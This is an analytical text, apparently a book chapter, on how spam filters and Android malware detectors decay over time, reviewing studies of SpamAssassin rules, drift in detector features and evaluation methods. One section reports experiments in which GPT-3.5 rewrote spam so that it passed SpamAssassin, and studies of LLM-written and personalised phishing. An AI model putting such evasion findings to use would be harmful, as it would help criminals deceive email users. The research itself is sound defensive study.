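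Between January 2001 and July 2003, spam moved almost steadily towards legitimate mail, while the average for legitimate mail barely changed. The model of Dalvi and colleagues predicts this pattern. Changing fashions in products could explain some movement in spam, but they don't obviously explain why it kept moving towards legitimate mail.

The paper plots only one of the 20 features, but reports that the others behaved similarly, as did other periods. Because each feature mixes many words, the plot does not show which words spammers dropped or how long any single cue lasted. Records of individual spam rules are better evidence for those questions. The averages also pool all senders, so they cannot show whether individual spammers changed their messages or the mix of spammers changed. Even when two averages move closer together, a classifier can still distinguish most of the messages in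 some cases.

In a further test that measured errors directly, the researchers trained a naive Bayes filter once, on the 1,000 oldest spam messages and the 1,000 oldest legitimate ones, and applied it without retraining to the following four years of mail. Its accuracy fell substantially. Another filter, trained on the same messages after a simulated spammer had altered them, lost almost no accuracy. Spam had changed enough to harm the first filter, but a simple model of the spammer could partly anticipate the direction of the change.

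### When fluent language becomes cheap

New technology can wear out a feature by making legitimate inputs easier to imitate. In the formula, c(x, y) falls while the gain stays the same, so opponents benefit from changes that were not worth making before.

Clumsy language is a cue of this kind. Bad grammar can be evidence of spam if spammers write worse than other people, but it does not make a message spam. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (Katyal, 2026) summarises a similar argument that Ferrara made in 2023 about automated social media accounts, or bots. Ferrara argued that the awkward sentences and repetition in bots' posts came from the templates and simple paraphrasing programs that their operators had at the time, and were never an essential part of automation.

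A spammer who wrote poor English once needed a skilled writer to produce fluent text. Large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, now do this for almost nothing. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) reports paying $2.45 to have a model rewrite 1,443 messages, or about 0.17 cents each. A spammer can send each rewritten message to thousands of people.

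Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, measured how widely attackers had adopted LLMs. They worked with Barracuda to analyze hundreds of thousands of malicious e-mails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can tell for certain whether an LLM wrote a particular e-mail, so they used programs that estimate this from the text.

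The researchers calibrated these detectors with e-mails sent before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. People almost certainly wrote those messages, so the researchers could count any that a detector labelled as AI-generated as false alarms. They also tested the detectors on e-mails they had generated with LLMs. All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI-generated e-mail after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise one, the researchers estimated that LLMs generated at least 51% of the spam by April 2025.

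The figure for business email compromise was at least 14%. In these attacks, a criminal typically writes to a senior person in an organisation, such as the chief financial officer, to ask for a payment. Barracuda notes that these attacks depend on precision. The figure may be lower because an attacker who spends hours on a single valuable target saves relatively little time by having an LLM write the message.

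The AI-generated e-mails were more formal and sophisticated than human-written attacks and had fewer grammatical errors. Some of the spam messages seemed to be reworded versions of one another. The AI-generated and human-written e-mails did not differ significantly in their sense of urgency, a common way of pressing people to act without thinking. Hao says in Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their e-mails, not to change their strategies. This evidence suggests that grammatical errors are becoming less common in spam but urgent requests are not.

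The study includes only malicious e-mails that Barracuda detected, so it leaves out AI-generated messages that got through, and the AI-generated share of all malicious e-mail could be different. The calibration also assumes that human-written attacks still resemble those from before ChatGPT. Most importantly, the study does not measure how much spam got past filters because of AI.

It also does not show how far the evidence weight of clumsy language has fallen, because that weight also depends on how common clumsy language is in legitimate mail. If LLMs have made it rarer by the same proportion in both classes, the weight has not changed.

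Clumsy phishing has not disappeared. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) randomly sampled 6,000 phishing e-mails from an APWG database and classified 3,937 of them as spear phishing, which is aimed at a particular person or group. LLMs rated only 51% of these messages as linguistically natural. The sample probably understates the quality of phishing in general, because people are more likely to notice and report a clumsy message. Some of the e-mails could also be old, although according to the paper, those from 2023 onwards may include AI-assisted ones.

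Only 8.6% of the same messages were personalised, but AI could increase the sender's gain from personalisation as well as reduce its cost. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants, in which a program searched the web for information about each person and wrote them a tailored e-mail. These e-mails got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing written by either a human or an LLM. If a spammer earns more from each delivered message, they can afford to spend more on changing it to get past a filter.

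### Tests on rewritten messages

Josten and Weis tested whether rewriting helps spam get past SpamAssassin. They took spam from the filter's public collection, which was almost 20 years old, and kept only messages that SpamAssassin still caught in its default configuration. They then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by current standards, to make the text less aggressive and replace wording typical of spam. For comparison, they used a simple program that replaced individual spam-like words from a list of more than 750.

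They ran the test with the original e-mail headers, which record technical information such as a message's route, and again with only a few basic headers. The table shows the share of messages that passed.

| Version of the e-mail | Rewritten by the LLM | Individual words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Original headers | 9.4% (107 of 1,135) | 0.4% (6 of 1,457) |
| Basic headers only | 73.7% (101 of 137) | 0% (0 of 189) |

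The paper's abstract compares a 73.7% success rate for rewriting whole passages with 0.4% for replacing words, but those figures come from different versions of the e-mails. Rewriting still worked much better, though how much it helped depended on the headers, which the LLM did not change. With most of the headers removed, SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam before any rewriting, and the 73.7% applies only to the few messages it had caught. With the original headers, SpamAssassin still caught more than 90% of the rewritten spam.

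*PiMRef* (2025) also found that SpamAssassin depends more on technical cues than on language. The rules that matched most often in its tests looked for features such as malformed addresses and HTML-only messages. SpamAssassin rarely flagged legitimate mail, but it missed most phishing. This was true even in older datasets, where LLMs cannot be the main reason.

Evidence from commercial filters is limited. Researchers at Teesside University sent 63 phishing e-mails written by GPT-4 to three providers. Yahoo let 10% through, Gmail 86% and Outlook 96%. The university's summary gives no figures for similar e-mails written by people, so the results do not show whether fluent language helped the e-mails get through.

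*CyberCane* (2026) includes that comparison, though with experimental detectors instead of commercial ones. The detectors were trained on human-written phishing, then tested on unfamiliar kinds of both LLM-written and human-written phishing. Legitimate mail came from the same source throughout, and the target for each detector was to flag no more than 1% of it. Most detectors did about equally well on both types. For example, a classifier based on word frequencies caught 91.7% of the LLM-written phishing and 89.8% of the human-written phishing.

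One method, which compared each message's wording with known phishing without using legitimate mail, did much worse. Its recall was 44.0% on human-written phishing and 27.2% on LLM-written phishing. The paper's explanation is that LLMs change the wording but keep the content. This explanation cannot be complete, because the word-frequency classifier also relied on wording and did no worse on LLM-written phishing. That classifier had also learned from legitimate mail, and enough of the differences between the two classes evidently remained.

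Exact matches are even easier to break than similar wording. Security companies often block known malicious files by their hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if any part of the file changes. According to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026), attackers now use AI to produce many versions of a file that work identically but have different hashes, which makes blocklists less useful. The article does not quantify this effect.

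Katyal compared bot-detection cues that are easy to fake with ones that are hard to fake, using 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts. One classifier used features of the text, such as the number of links and capital letters. Another used the account's age, followers and other profile details. Katyal then used a program to make the bots' posts look more human, for example by including fewer links and hashtags. The text classifier's AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. When Katyal altered the text features directly to match human values, the AUROC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing.

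The account-based classifier scored 0.977 in cross-validation on the original accounts, and its performance hardly changed in either test because Katyal altered only the text. Katyal did not use an LLM for the rewriting, so the experiment shows what would happen if bots matched human writing on these features, but not how closely today's bots match it.

The cost of faking an account's history can fall too. In Katyal's data, 46% of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with about 1% of the bots. Large platforms have since started selling verification, and bot operators can buy old accounts on grey markets.

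## How long spam-filter rules kept working

A single cue is hard to follow for years in a filter that keeps relearning its weights. SpamAssassin is easier to study because its developers write each cue as a separate, named rule, and old releases remain available. Researchers can take a rule from 2002, run it on spam from any year and count the messages it matches.

### Rules, scores and releases

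Many of SpamAssassin's rules are text patterns in a message's body or headers. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a rule that matches "Vagira", "Vigara", "Viaggra" and "Viaegra". Every rule has a score, and SpamAssassin treats a message as spam if the scores of the rules it matches add up to more than a threshold, usually 5.0. A score works like an evidence weight, but it is a number of points rather than the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. SpamAssassin's official list gives each test's name, description and default score, which may differ in other releases.

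Guerra and colleagues compared the rules in six releases. The last column is the share of the previous release's rules that the developers removed.

| Release | Date | Rules | Added | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | October 2002 | 655 | – | – | – |
| 2.6.4 | July 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 | 53% |
| 3.0.0 | June 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 | 53% |
| 3.1.0 | June 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 | 26% |
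| 3.2.0 | January 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 | 46% |
| 3.3.0 | June 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 | 40% |

Adjusted for the time between releases, the developers' removal rate was about 33 rules a year for every 100 in use. If that rate were constant, the average rule would last about three years, but some rules from 2002 were still in the 2009 release.

The table records developers' decisions, which are only indirect evidence of whether a rule still worked. Developers might remove a working rule because a better one covered the same messages, or keep a useless one because nobody had checked it. Researchers had to run the rules on dated collections of spam to find out how often the cues occurred.

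### Counting extinct rules

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) ran SpamAssassin on several years of spam and sorted its tests by how the share of matching messages changed from month to month. They called a test "extinct" if its share fell to zero or nearly zero, and in "co-existence" with the filter if spammers kept using the tactic it detected. Tests with large fluctuations or a mixture of trends were "complex".

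In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman (2008) repeated the study with 169,274 spam messages that mail servers in South Africa received between July 2003 and August 2007.

| Trend | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 236 tests (48%) | 316 tests (51%) |
| Persistent (co-existence) | 64 tests (13%) | 197 tests (31%) |
| Mixed (complex) | 195 tests (39%) | 111 tests (18%) |

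The replication's text gives a total of 634 tests, although the counts in its table add up to 624.

In both studies about half the tests were extinct, but the agreement means less than it seems to. Pu and Webb had not published their method of sorting the tests, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own. They first added up a test's month-to-month changes. If f(s, n) is the share of spam in month n that matches test s, the total is

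c(s) = Σ |f(s, n) − f(s, n+1)|

Tests with a high total were mixed. Each remaining test then received points for every month: 10 if it matched between 10% and 80% of messages, 5 if it matched fewer, 1 if it matched more, and −10 if it matched none. A test with no matches in the final month, M, received −1,000 for that month. Irwin and Friedman combined the points b(s, n) so that recent months counted most:

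e(s) = Σ b(s, n) / (M − n + 1)²

A test was persistent if e(s) was above zero, and extinct otherwise.

The final month has full weight, the month before it a quarter and the one before that a ninth. The earlier months can contribute at most about 6.4 points in total, so a test with no matches in the final month is always classified as extinct. This includes tests that never matched anything in the four years, which cannot have died out during the study. But a test whose matches slowly fell from 8% of spam to one message a month would still get 5 points for every month and be classified as persistent.

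A rule for a rare cue can also match nothing in a given month by chance. The replication averaged 3,385 messages a month, so a rule that matches one spam in 3,000 would have about a one-in-three chance of matching nothing in a typical month. Pu and Webb had 38,889 messages a month, of which the same rule would match about 13.

Irwin and Friedman's choice of release creates a bias in the other direction. They used SpamAssassin 3.2.3, and they found that the 3.2 series kept only 383 of the 795 tests in the 3.1 series, so their count leaves out many rules that the developers had already discarded. From January 2006, the collection also included mail from a school network with about 3,000 users, and another server had already filtered that mail with blocklists. The 51% figure is the share of tests that were missing at the end of one collection, and should not be read as the failure rate of spam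 rules.

### Six releases and twelve years of spam

Guerra and colleagues reduced the problem of discarded rules by running all six releases in the table above on the same 2.2 million e-mails, which one archive had collected with spam traps between 1998 and 2010. They switched off rules that depended on outside information, such as blocklists, because they could not reconstruct what those lists had contained each year.

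The first measurement was the average number of each release's new rules that a spam message matched. This number was highest in the year of the release and then fell for every release except 3.3.0, which had only just come out. It fell more slowly for the rules from 2002 than for the others.

They then compared how common individual cues were before and after SpamAssassin began to detect them. Most became less common. These are some of the larger changes in each direction:

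| Rule | What it looks for | First release studied | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSGID_OUTLOOK_INVALID | a badly imitated Outlook message identifier | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| SUBJ_ALL_CAPS | a subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| MIME_HTML_ONLY | a message in web code with no plain-text version | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| SUBJ_ILLEGAL_CHARS | forbidden characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
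| HELO_DYNAMIC_IPADDR2 | a sending computer whose name suggests a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |

The table gives only one average before the release date and one after, so it does not show how quickly a cue disappeared. SUBJ_ALL_CAPS could have dropped to 1% within weeks or over several years.

Publishing a rule doesn't necessarily make spammers abandon a tactic, as the cues that spread show. Five of the ten examples that Guerra and colleagues list concern the greeting in which a sending computer gives its name. During these years spammers moved to botnets, networks of hijacked computers, many of them in people's homes. More spam would then have come from computers with home-connection names, regardless of what filters did. The use of forbidden characters is harder to explain. It dropped after the 2003 release, then rose, and didn't decline again until after 2008.

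Old and new tactics were also in use at the same time. For each message, the researchers identified the release with the most matching rules. In 2010, this was the newest release for 60% of spam, the 2007 release for more than 15%, and a release from 2005 or earlier for the rest. Some spammers may have been using old bulk-mail software or may not have known about newer techniques. This mix of tactics is one reason to keep some old rules, especially since abandoned tactics can return.

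### The argument that spam changes slowly

At a conference in 2004, Terry Sullivan called spam's volatility a myth and concluded that spam evolves slowly. Sullivan had applied principal component analysis to the results of running SpamAssassin's rules on a collection of spam, reducing them to two composite variables. According to Guerra and colleagues, these variables captured 86% of the information in the results. The variable that captured 70% did not change over time, while the one that captured 16% did.

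Guerra and colleagues report that the collection contained 2,500 messages. Juntunen, who supplied the spam and ran SpamAssassin on it, gives a figure of about 12,000, all received since late 2000, in a mailing-list post (*Re: spambayes-dev Digest*, 2004). Sullivan may have analysed only a sample of these. All the spam came from one person, and SpamAssassin could not detect new tactics that its rules did not describe.

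Even with a perfect collection, the result would be compatible with many cues having disappeared. Suppose a rule matches 13% of spam in the first half of a collection and 1% in the second, as SUBJ_ALL_CAPS did before and after its release. The overall share is 7%, so the variance of this yes-or-no feature is 0.07 × 0.93, or about 0.065. The difference between the halves contributes 0.06², or 0.0036, less than 6% of the variance. Almost all the variation is between messages from the same period, because most spam lacks the cue even in the first half. Yet a filter that relied on the rule would lose more than nine-tenths of its matches.

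Sullivan's finding is better evidence about spam as a whole than about any one rule, because the mix of broad types of spam may be fairly stable while the particular cues within each type appear and disappear.

A filter's overall performance can also stay steady while its rules change. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, a 2004 undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness had not changed substantially in two years, while both the filter and spam evolved. That result depended on developers continuing to update the rules.

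Guerra and colleagues grouped messages by which releases caught them, using content rules alone and a threshold of 5.0. Their data give an idea of how well a filter works without updates. Combining their groups gives a recall over the whole archive of about 30% for the 2002 release and 87% for the 2009 release. The comparison favors the 2009 release because its developers had seen most of this spam before they wrote its rules. Both figures would probably be higher with the blocklists switched on.

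### Whether spammers reacted to the rules

Guerra and colleagues think much of the decline happened because spammers noticed that SpamAssassin had detected their tactics and switched to others. But developers write rules for spam that is common at the time. If tactics go in and out of use regardless of SpamAssassin, a rule written when a tactic was most common will usually match less spam later.

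Some spam campaigns end quickly. Microsoft's *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006) describes messages with the subject line "Dan Rather must be fired!", which appeared in September 2004 after a controversy over that journalist's television report. The campaign lasted nine days. Campaigns promoting particular stocks usually lasted about a week, and the post suggests that they stopped because the spammer had already sold the shares at a profit. A rule written for the Dan Rather subject line on the fifth day would have stopped matching on the tenth because the campaign had ended, not because the spammer had reacted to the rule.

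Sharma, Myers and Lewis (2007), in *Continual feature selection*, write that a feature may be very important at one time and irrelevant a few months later as spam campaigns change. They worked for Proofpoint, a company that sells spam filters, so they had a commercial interest in frequent updates.

In Guerra and colleagues' data, the share of spam for which a release was best peaked in the year before it came out, for every release from 2003 onwards. The researchers take this as a sign that developers base a release on the spam they have seen and that spammers abandon those tactics once it appears. But basing a release on past spam is enough to produce an early peak, so the peak doesn't show whether spammers reacted to the release. Yearly figures also can't show whether a decline began just before or just after a release.

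Their most striking example is release 3.2.0, which they date to January 2007. It was the best release for more than 65% of spam from 2006 and less than 30% of spam from 2007. A change in the archive, rather than a rapid reaction by spammers, may explain this drop. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) reports that one of the archive's spam traps accepted mail for any name at its domain. The trap received more and more spam during 2006, most of it duplicates, and the archive's owner disabled it after that year. If those duplicates matched the rules in 3.2.0 especially well, the release's share would have fallen sharply in 2007 even if spammers had changed nothing.

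The measure also exaggerates the failure of old rules, because it counts each message towards the release with the most matching rules. A message that matches six rules in 3.2.0 counts towards 3.3.0 if it matches seven there. The share for 3.2.0 can therefore fall even if its rules match as much spam as before.

A similar timing problem arises with the web code that spammers used to disguise their text. Pu and Webb found that this tactic became common in 2003 and began a slow decline at the end of that year, which they attributed to better filters. Guerra and colleagues saw support for this explanation in SpamAssassin, which first included rules for the tactic in release 3.0.0. But that release came out in 2004, so it cannot have started the decline. Spammers could still have been reacting to other filters, which may have detected the tactic earlier.

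In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), Justin Mason, one of SpamAssassin's developers, looked for a reaction at a finer scale by following one rule, MIME_BOUND_DD_DIGITS. The rule recognised a particular format for the line separating the parts of a message. From January 2004 to May 2005, it matched 17.46% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail.

The rule entered the project's public code on 16 May 2004 and reached users with release 3.0.0 in mid-September, though Guerra and colleagues date the release to June. If spammers were reading the code, the rule's matches should have dropped in late May. If they were responding to the finished product, the drop should have come in the autumn. Mason counted matches in two-hour intervals and found that the rule worked about equally well throughout the four months before the release. It declined somewhat afterwards, but very slowly, and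 still matched a good portion of spam in May 2005.

Mason guessed that the rule may have lasted because many spammers used pirated bulk-mail software that they could not easily update, and because SpamAssassin was a less important target than the filters of a large provider such as AOL. The software writes the separating line, so a spammer who could easily reword an advertisement might not know how to change that line. Mason chose this rule to show that very successful rules can last, so it is not evidence of how long ordinary rules last.

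The message groups in Guerra and colleagues' study provide broader evidence that many spammers did not react. Messages in one group mostly got past SpamAssassin releases up to 2005, but the 2007 and 2009 releases caught about 99% of them. This kind of spam became the most common around 2004 and still made up almost half of all spam at the end of the archive, about three years after SpamAssassin began catching nearly all of it.

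There is also evidence that some spammers responded to filters. In 2004 Geoff Hulten of Microsoft presented a comparison of two samples of Hotmail spam collected about a year apart. According to conference notes on a wiki belonging to Apache (2004), the foundation that hosts SpamAssassin, spammers had added links to innocent websites in 10% of the 2004 sample and none of the 2003 sample. Such links do nothing to sell a product, and the note-taker thought they were an attack on a blocklist of websites advertised in spam. The average number of evasion tricks per message also rose from 1.33 to 1.73.

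In the same comparison, advertisements for Viagra and similar products doubled from 17% to 34% of spam, while those for graphic pornography fell from 13% to 7%. A rule for pornographic terms could have lost about half its matches in a year simply because spammers were advertising other products.

To measure a rule's effect on spammers, researchers would need to compare the tactic it targets with equally common tactics that no rule targets. If both declined at the same rate, the rule would have had no detectable effect. None of these researchers made that comparison. Their data suggest that some spammers adapted to filters, many did not, and a large but unknown share of the decline would have happened anyway.

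### What spam alone can't show

These archives contain almost only spam, so they show how often a cue occurs in spam, which is the numerator of its likelihood ratio, but not how often it occurs in legitimate mail.

The share of spam matching SUBJ_ALL_CAPS, a rule that detects subject lines written entirely in capitals, fell from 13% to 1%. If the share of legitimate messages matching the rule stayed at 0.5%, the likelihood ratio fell from 26 to 2, and the evidence weight (the ratio's natural logarithm) fell from 3.3 to 0.7. If the legitimate share had instead dropped to 0.04% because people also stopped writing such subject lines, the ratio would still be 25, and the rule would not be obsolete even though it matched fewer messages.

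A cue can also become weaker evidence as it becomes more common in spam. SUBJ_ILLEGAL_CHARS went from matching 1% of spam to matching 5%. If its matches in legitimate mail had meanwhile risen from 0.1% to 2%, perhaps because of a faulty mail program, the likelihood ratio would have fallen from 10 to 2.5. In these studies, "extinct" means rare in spam and "persistent" means still present in it, so neither term shows whether the rule's score was right. Mason's history is a partial exception because it also counts matches in legitimate mail, as SpamAssassin's developers do when they test rules on labelled messages.

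Adding legitimate mail from another source does not solve the problem. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda's *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (2018) combined spam from 2000 to 2016 with legitimate messages from Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. A word that became common in both kinds of mail after 2001 would look like evidence of spam, because only the spam is recent enough to contain it. Names and subjects peculiar to Enron would look like evidence of legitimate mail, much as "george" did in Spambase. Researchers need spam and legitimate mail from the same users and periods to track how a rule's likelihood ratio changes over time.

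## Which features cause the decay of malware detectors

Unlike the spam archives, collections of Android apps include dated examples of both malware and benign apps. Researchers can therefore train a detector on one year's apps, run it on later ones, and see which features changed the scores. Most of the studies below use AndroZoo, a public archive of millions of apps, and count an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flag it and as benign if none does.

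### From an app to a list of features

An Android app is a single archive file that contains a manifest and compiled code. The manifest lists the permissions and hardware the app needs, its screens and background services, and the "intents" (requests and system events) it responds to. Drebin, a 2014 detector that many later studies use as a baseline, reads both the manifest and the code without running the app and extracts each permission, intent, sensitive function call and web address as a piece of text.

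Every distinct piece of text in the training apps becomes a feature, with the value 1 if an app contains it and 0 if not. Each app's features form a very long list of ones and zeros.

Drebin then trains a linear support vector machine (SVM), which learns a weight w for each feature and one constant b. An app's score is the constant plus the weights of all the features it contains:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

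The detector classifies an app as malware if its score is zero or higher, so a positive weight counts towards malware and a negative one towards a benign verdict. These weights work much like the evidence weights in a spam filter, but the SVM fits them all together. Each weight therefore also depends on which features tend to occur in the same apps, and is not simply the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Most of the features are proxies; containing the address www.google.com, for example, does not make an app harmless.

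### Testing only on later apps

By the late 2010s, papers on Android malware were reporting F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 is the F-score of the landslide study, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of malware detectors' success in tests came from how researchers had arranged those tests. The usual method was ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the apps at random into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth and repeats until each part has served as the test. Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts some members of almost every family into the training set, so the detector can learn from families that appeared after many of the apps it is tested on, which is impossible in real use.

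The paper sets three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Within each test period, the malicious and benign apps must come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in the wild, which the paper puts at about 10% for Android.

Without the second rule, a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the system functions they call. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (2022) paired older malware with newer benign apps, and its detector reached 99.27% accuracy by learning this difference in age.

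Pendlebury and colleagues applied the rules to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They tested Drebin and MaMaDroid, a detector that models the order in which an app's functions call one another. The table gives F1 scores when malware makes up 10% of both the training and test sets.

| Arrangement of the test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malware and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
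| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Breaking the third rule can hide the decay completely. When 90% of the apps in training and testing were malware, the time-ordered F1 was 0.94 for Drebin and 0.96 for MaMaDroid. A program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on such a test, because its recall would be 100% and its precision 90%.

To compare detectors over a whole test period, Pendlebury and colleagues compute a measure such as F1 for each month and take the area under the resulting curve. If f(k) is the value in month k and there are N months, the area under time is

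AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

AUT (area under time) does not show how fast a detector decays. A detector with F1 scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months has an AUT of (0.7 + 0.5)/2, or 0.6, the same as one that scores 0.6 every month. Over 24 months, a neural network using Drebin's features had a higher AUT than Drebin (0.64 versus 0.58), but Drebin performed better for the first few months.

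*Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found striking differences in performance between two standard datasets that covered the same period and followed the accepted guidelines. Following the guidelines therefore does not make decay figures comparable across datasets, because each figure describes a detector on a particular collection of apps.

### Decay from 2013 to 2025

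The longest current measurements of this kind come from Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, a dataset of 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025. It omits 2015, for which AndroZoo had too few usable entries. The researchers trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on later years without updating them. These are the results for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, using 2,390 features of Drebin's type:

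| Test apps | F1 (%) | ROC-AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 91.6 ± 5.5 | 98.4 ± 1.2 |
| 2016–2017 | 40.3 ± 31.8 | 82.3 ± 11.0 |
| 2018–2025 | 35.7 ± 24.3 | 84.0 ± 12.8 |

ROC-AUC is the same metric as the AUROC in the hospital study, given here as a percentage. It depends only on how the detector ranks apps, while F1 also depends on the threshold and on how common malware is in the test set.

The ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs and over the years in each period. The middle row covers only two years, so if the five runs agreed closely, a deviation of 31.8 around 40.3 means an F1 of about 72 in one year and below 10 in the other, with the average far from both. The bad year was probably 2017, because *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), which uses a related dataset of about a million apps, reports a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017. Its detectors then recovered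 somewhat from 2019 to 2022 and dropped again in 2024, so on this evidence decay is not steady.

Detectors using other kinds of features also decayed. Kamol and colleagues ran LightGBM on records of what each app did when executed, and its F1 fell from 85.2 in 2014 to 25.3 in the last period. With features of the app's function-call structure, it fell from 91.5 to 29.8. The best combination of feature types still had an F1 of 47.9 in the last period.

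### Threshold, class mix or features

F1 fell by more than half while ROC-AUC fell by about 15 points, so something other than obsolete features might have caused some of the decline.

The class mix is the easiest possible cause to check. Malware made up 32% of the apps in 2014, 44% in 2016 and 29% in 2017, so a change in the mix can't explain the collapse in 2016 and 2017. The mix does matter later, since only 612 of the 48,622 apps from 2025, or 1.3%, are malware. A detector that always caught 90% of malware and flagged 3% of benign apps would have an F1 of 92 on the 2014 mix and 42 on the 2025 mix. But its average F1 from 2018 to 2025 would still be about 80, far above LightGBM's 35.7.

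Haque and colleagues provide similar evidence, using error rates that don't depend on the mix of malware and benign apps. Their LightGBM detector, trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, missed 1.7% of malware from the same period, 50.5% in 2016–2017 and 64.1% from 2018 on. Over the same periods, the share of benign apps it flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.9% and then 1.3%. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) reports the same pattern, with detectors missing more and more malware while their accuracy on benign apps stayed stable.

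That pattern suggests that malware's scores fell while benign apps' scores stayed the same. If so, a lower threshold would recover part of the loss. A rough estimate of that part assumes that each class's scores follow a bell curve and that the two curves have the same width. With an ROC-AUC of 98.4, the best threshold for the 2014 mix then gives an F1 of about 91, close to the measured 91.6. With the 2016–2017 ROC-AUC of 82.3, the best F1 is about 68. Slightly less than half of the fall in F1 from 91.6 to 40.3 would then come from worse ranking, which no threshold can repair, and the rest from a threshold that no longer suits the scores. The true split could be quite different, since real scores need not follow bell curves.

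The two losses can also have the same cause. When malware no longer shows a cue that the detector relies on, the detector gives it lower scores. Some malicious apps then rank below benign ones, while others still rank above nearly all benign apps but fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would detect the second group again, but it would not make the cue any more valid.

### What the detectors rely on

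Kamol and colleagues also measured how much each type of feature contributed to the scores in each period. They used SHAP, which divides a model's output for an app among the app's features, and added up the results by type. Web addresses accounted for 24% of the total in 2014 and 23% in 2018–2025. The share from requested permissions rose from 19% to 22% and the share from suspicious function calls rose from 10% to 16%, while the share from intents fell from 12% to 10%.

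These shares show that the detectors kept relying on the same broad kinds of evidence while their performance collapsed. They don't show whether that evidence was still good, because a feature that pushes scores strongly in the wrong direction also gets a high share.

Individual features were much less stable than feature types. Haque and colleagues compared the 100 most important features in consecutive months and found a Jaccard distance close to 0.9, which means about 18 features appeared in both lists. But they computed each month's list from only 100 test apps, so chance differences between such small samples may explain much of the turnover.

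### T-stability

A detector could also decay because new malware contains features that no training app contained. *Is It Overkill?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) tested this on Android apps from 2015 to 2021. It selected 20,000 features from the first three months, then retrained one detector every month with that fixed list and another with a newly selected list each time. The two did about equally well throughout, although only about 2,100 of the original features still occurred in any app by the end of 2021. A third detector, which was never retrained, decayed. Evidently the old features still held enough information to detect new malware, and the third detector decayed because of the weights it gave them.

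To find out which feature weights cause the decay, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, reused the data of Pendlebury and colleagues. They trained Drebin's SVM on the 2014 apps, which yielded 465,608 features. The average score for malware started above zero, fell month by month and turned negative after ten months of testing. The average for benign apps hardly changed.

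Because the score is a sum, the decline can be divided among the features. Let pⱼ(t) be the share of malware that contains feature j in month t. The average malware score in that month is

b + Σ wⱼ pⱼ(t)

The weights are fixed, so only the shares can change the average. Angioni and colleagues fit a straight line to each feature's monthly shares and call its slope mⱼ. The average score then changes by about Σ wⱼmⱼ per month, and each feature's contribution is its T-stability:

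δⱼ = wⱼ × mⱼ

A negative value means that the feature is dragging malware towards a benign verdict. The address www.google.com had a weight of −0.437, so the SVM counted it as a sign of a benign app. (The paper's text calls the weight positive, but its table and the sign of the result show otherwise.) The address was spreading in malware with a slope of 0.0488, or almost five percentage points a month. Its T-stability is

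−0.437 × 0.0488 = −0.0213

The address therefore took about 0.02 off the average malware score each month. These are some of the features with large negative values:

| Feature | Weight | Slope in malware | T-stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address www.google.com | −0.437 | 0.0488 | −0.0213 |
| Intent to view something, such as a web page | −0.462 | 0.0220 | −0.0102 |
| Full-screen advertisement from RevMob | −0.349 | 0.0178 | −0.0062 |
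| Intent announcing a newly installed app | 0.703 | −0.0319 | −0.0224 |
| Intent announcing that the user has unlocked the phone | 0.803 | −0.0263 | −0.0212 |
| DES, an old encryption method | 0.489 | −0.0182 | −0.0089 |
| A screen named after "feiwoone" | 1.142 | −0.0088 | −0.0100 |

The top three features in the table are signs of benign software that were becoming more common in malware, and the other four are signs of malware that were becoming less common in it. The "feiwoone" screen has by far the largest weight, but it was disappearing slowly, so it contributed less than half as much to the decay as the installation intent.

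According to the paper, roughly 100 of the 465,608 features caused most of the decay, and the rest had values very close to zero. The plot behind this claim shows only the 10,000 lowest values, so it omits any features that pushed malware scores up.

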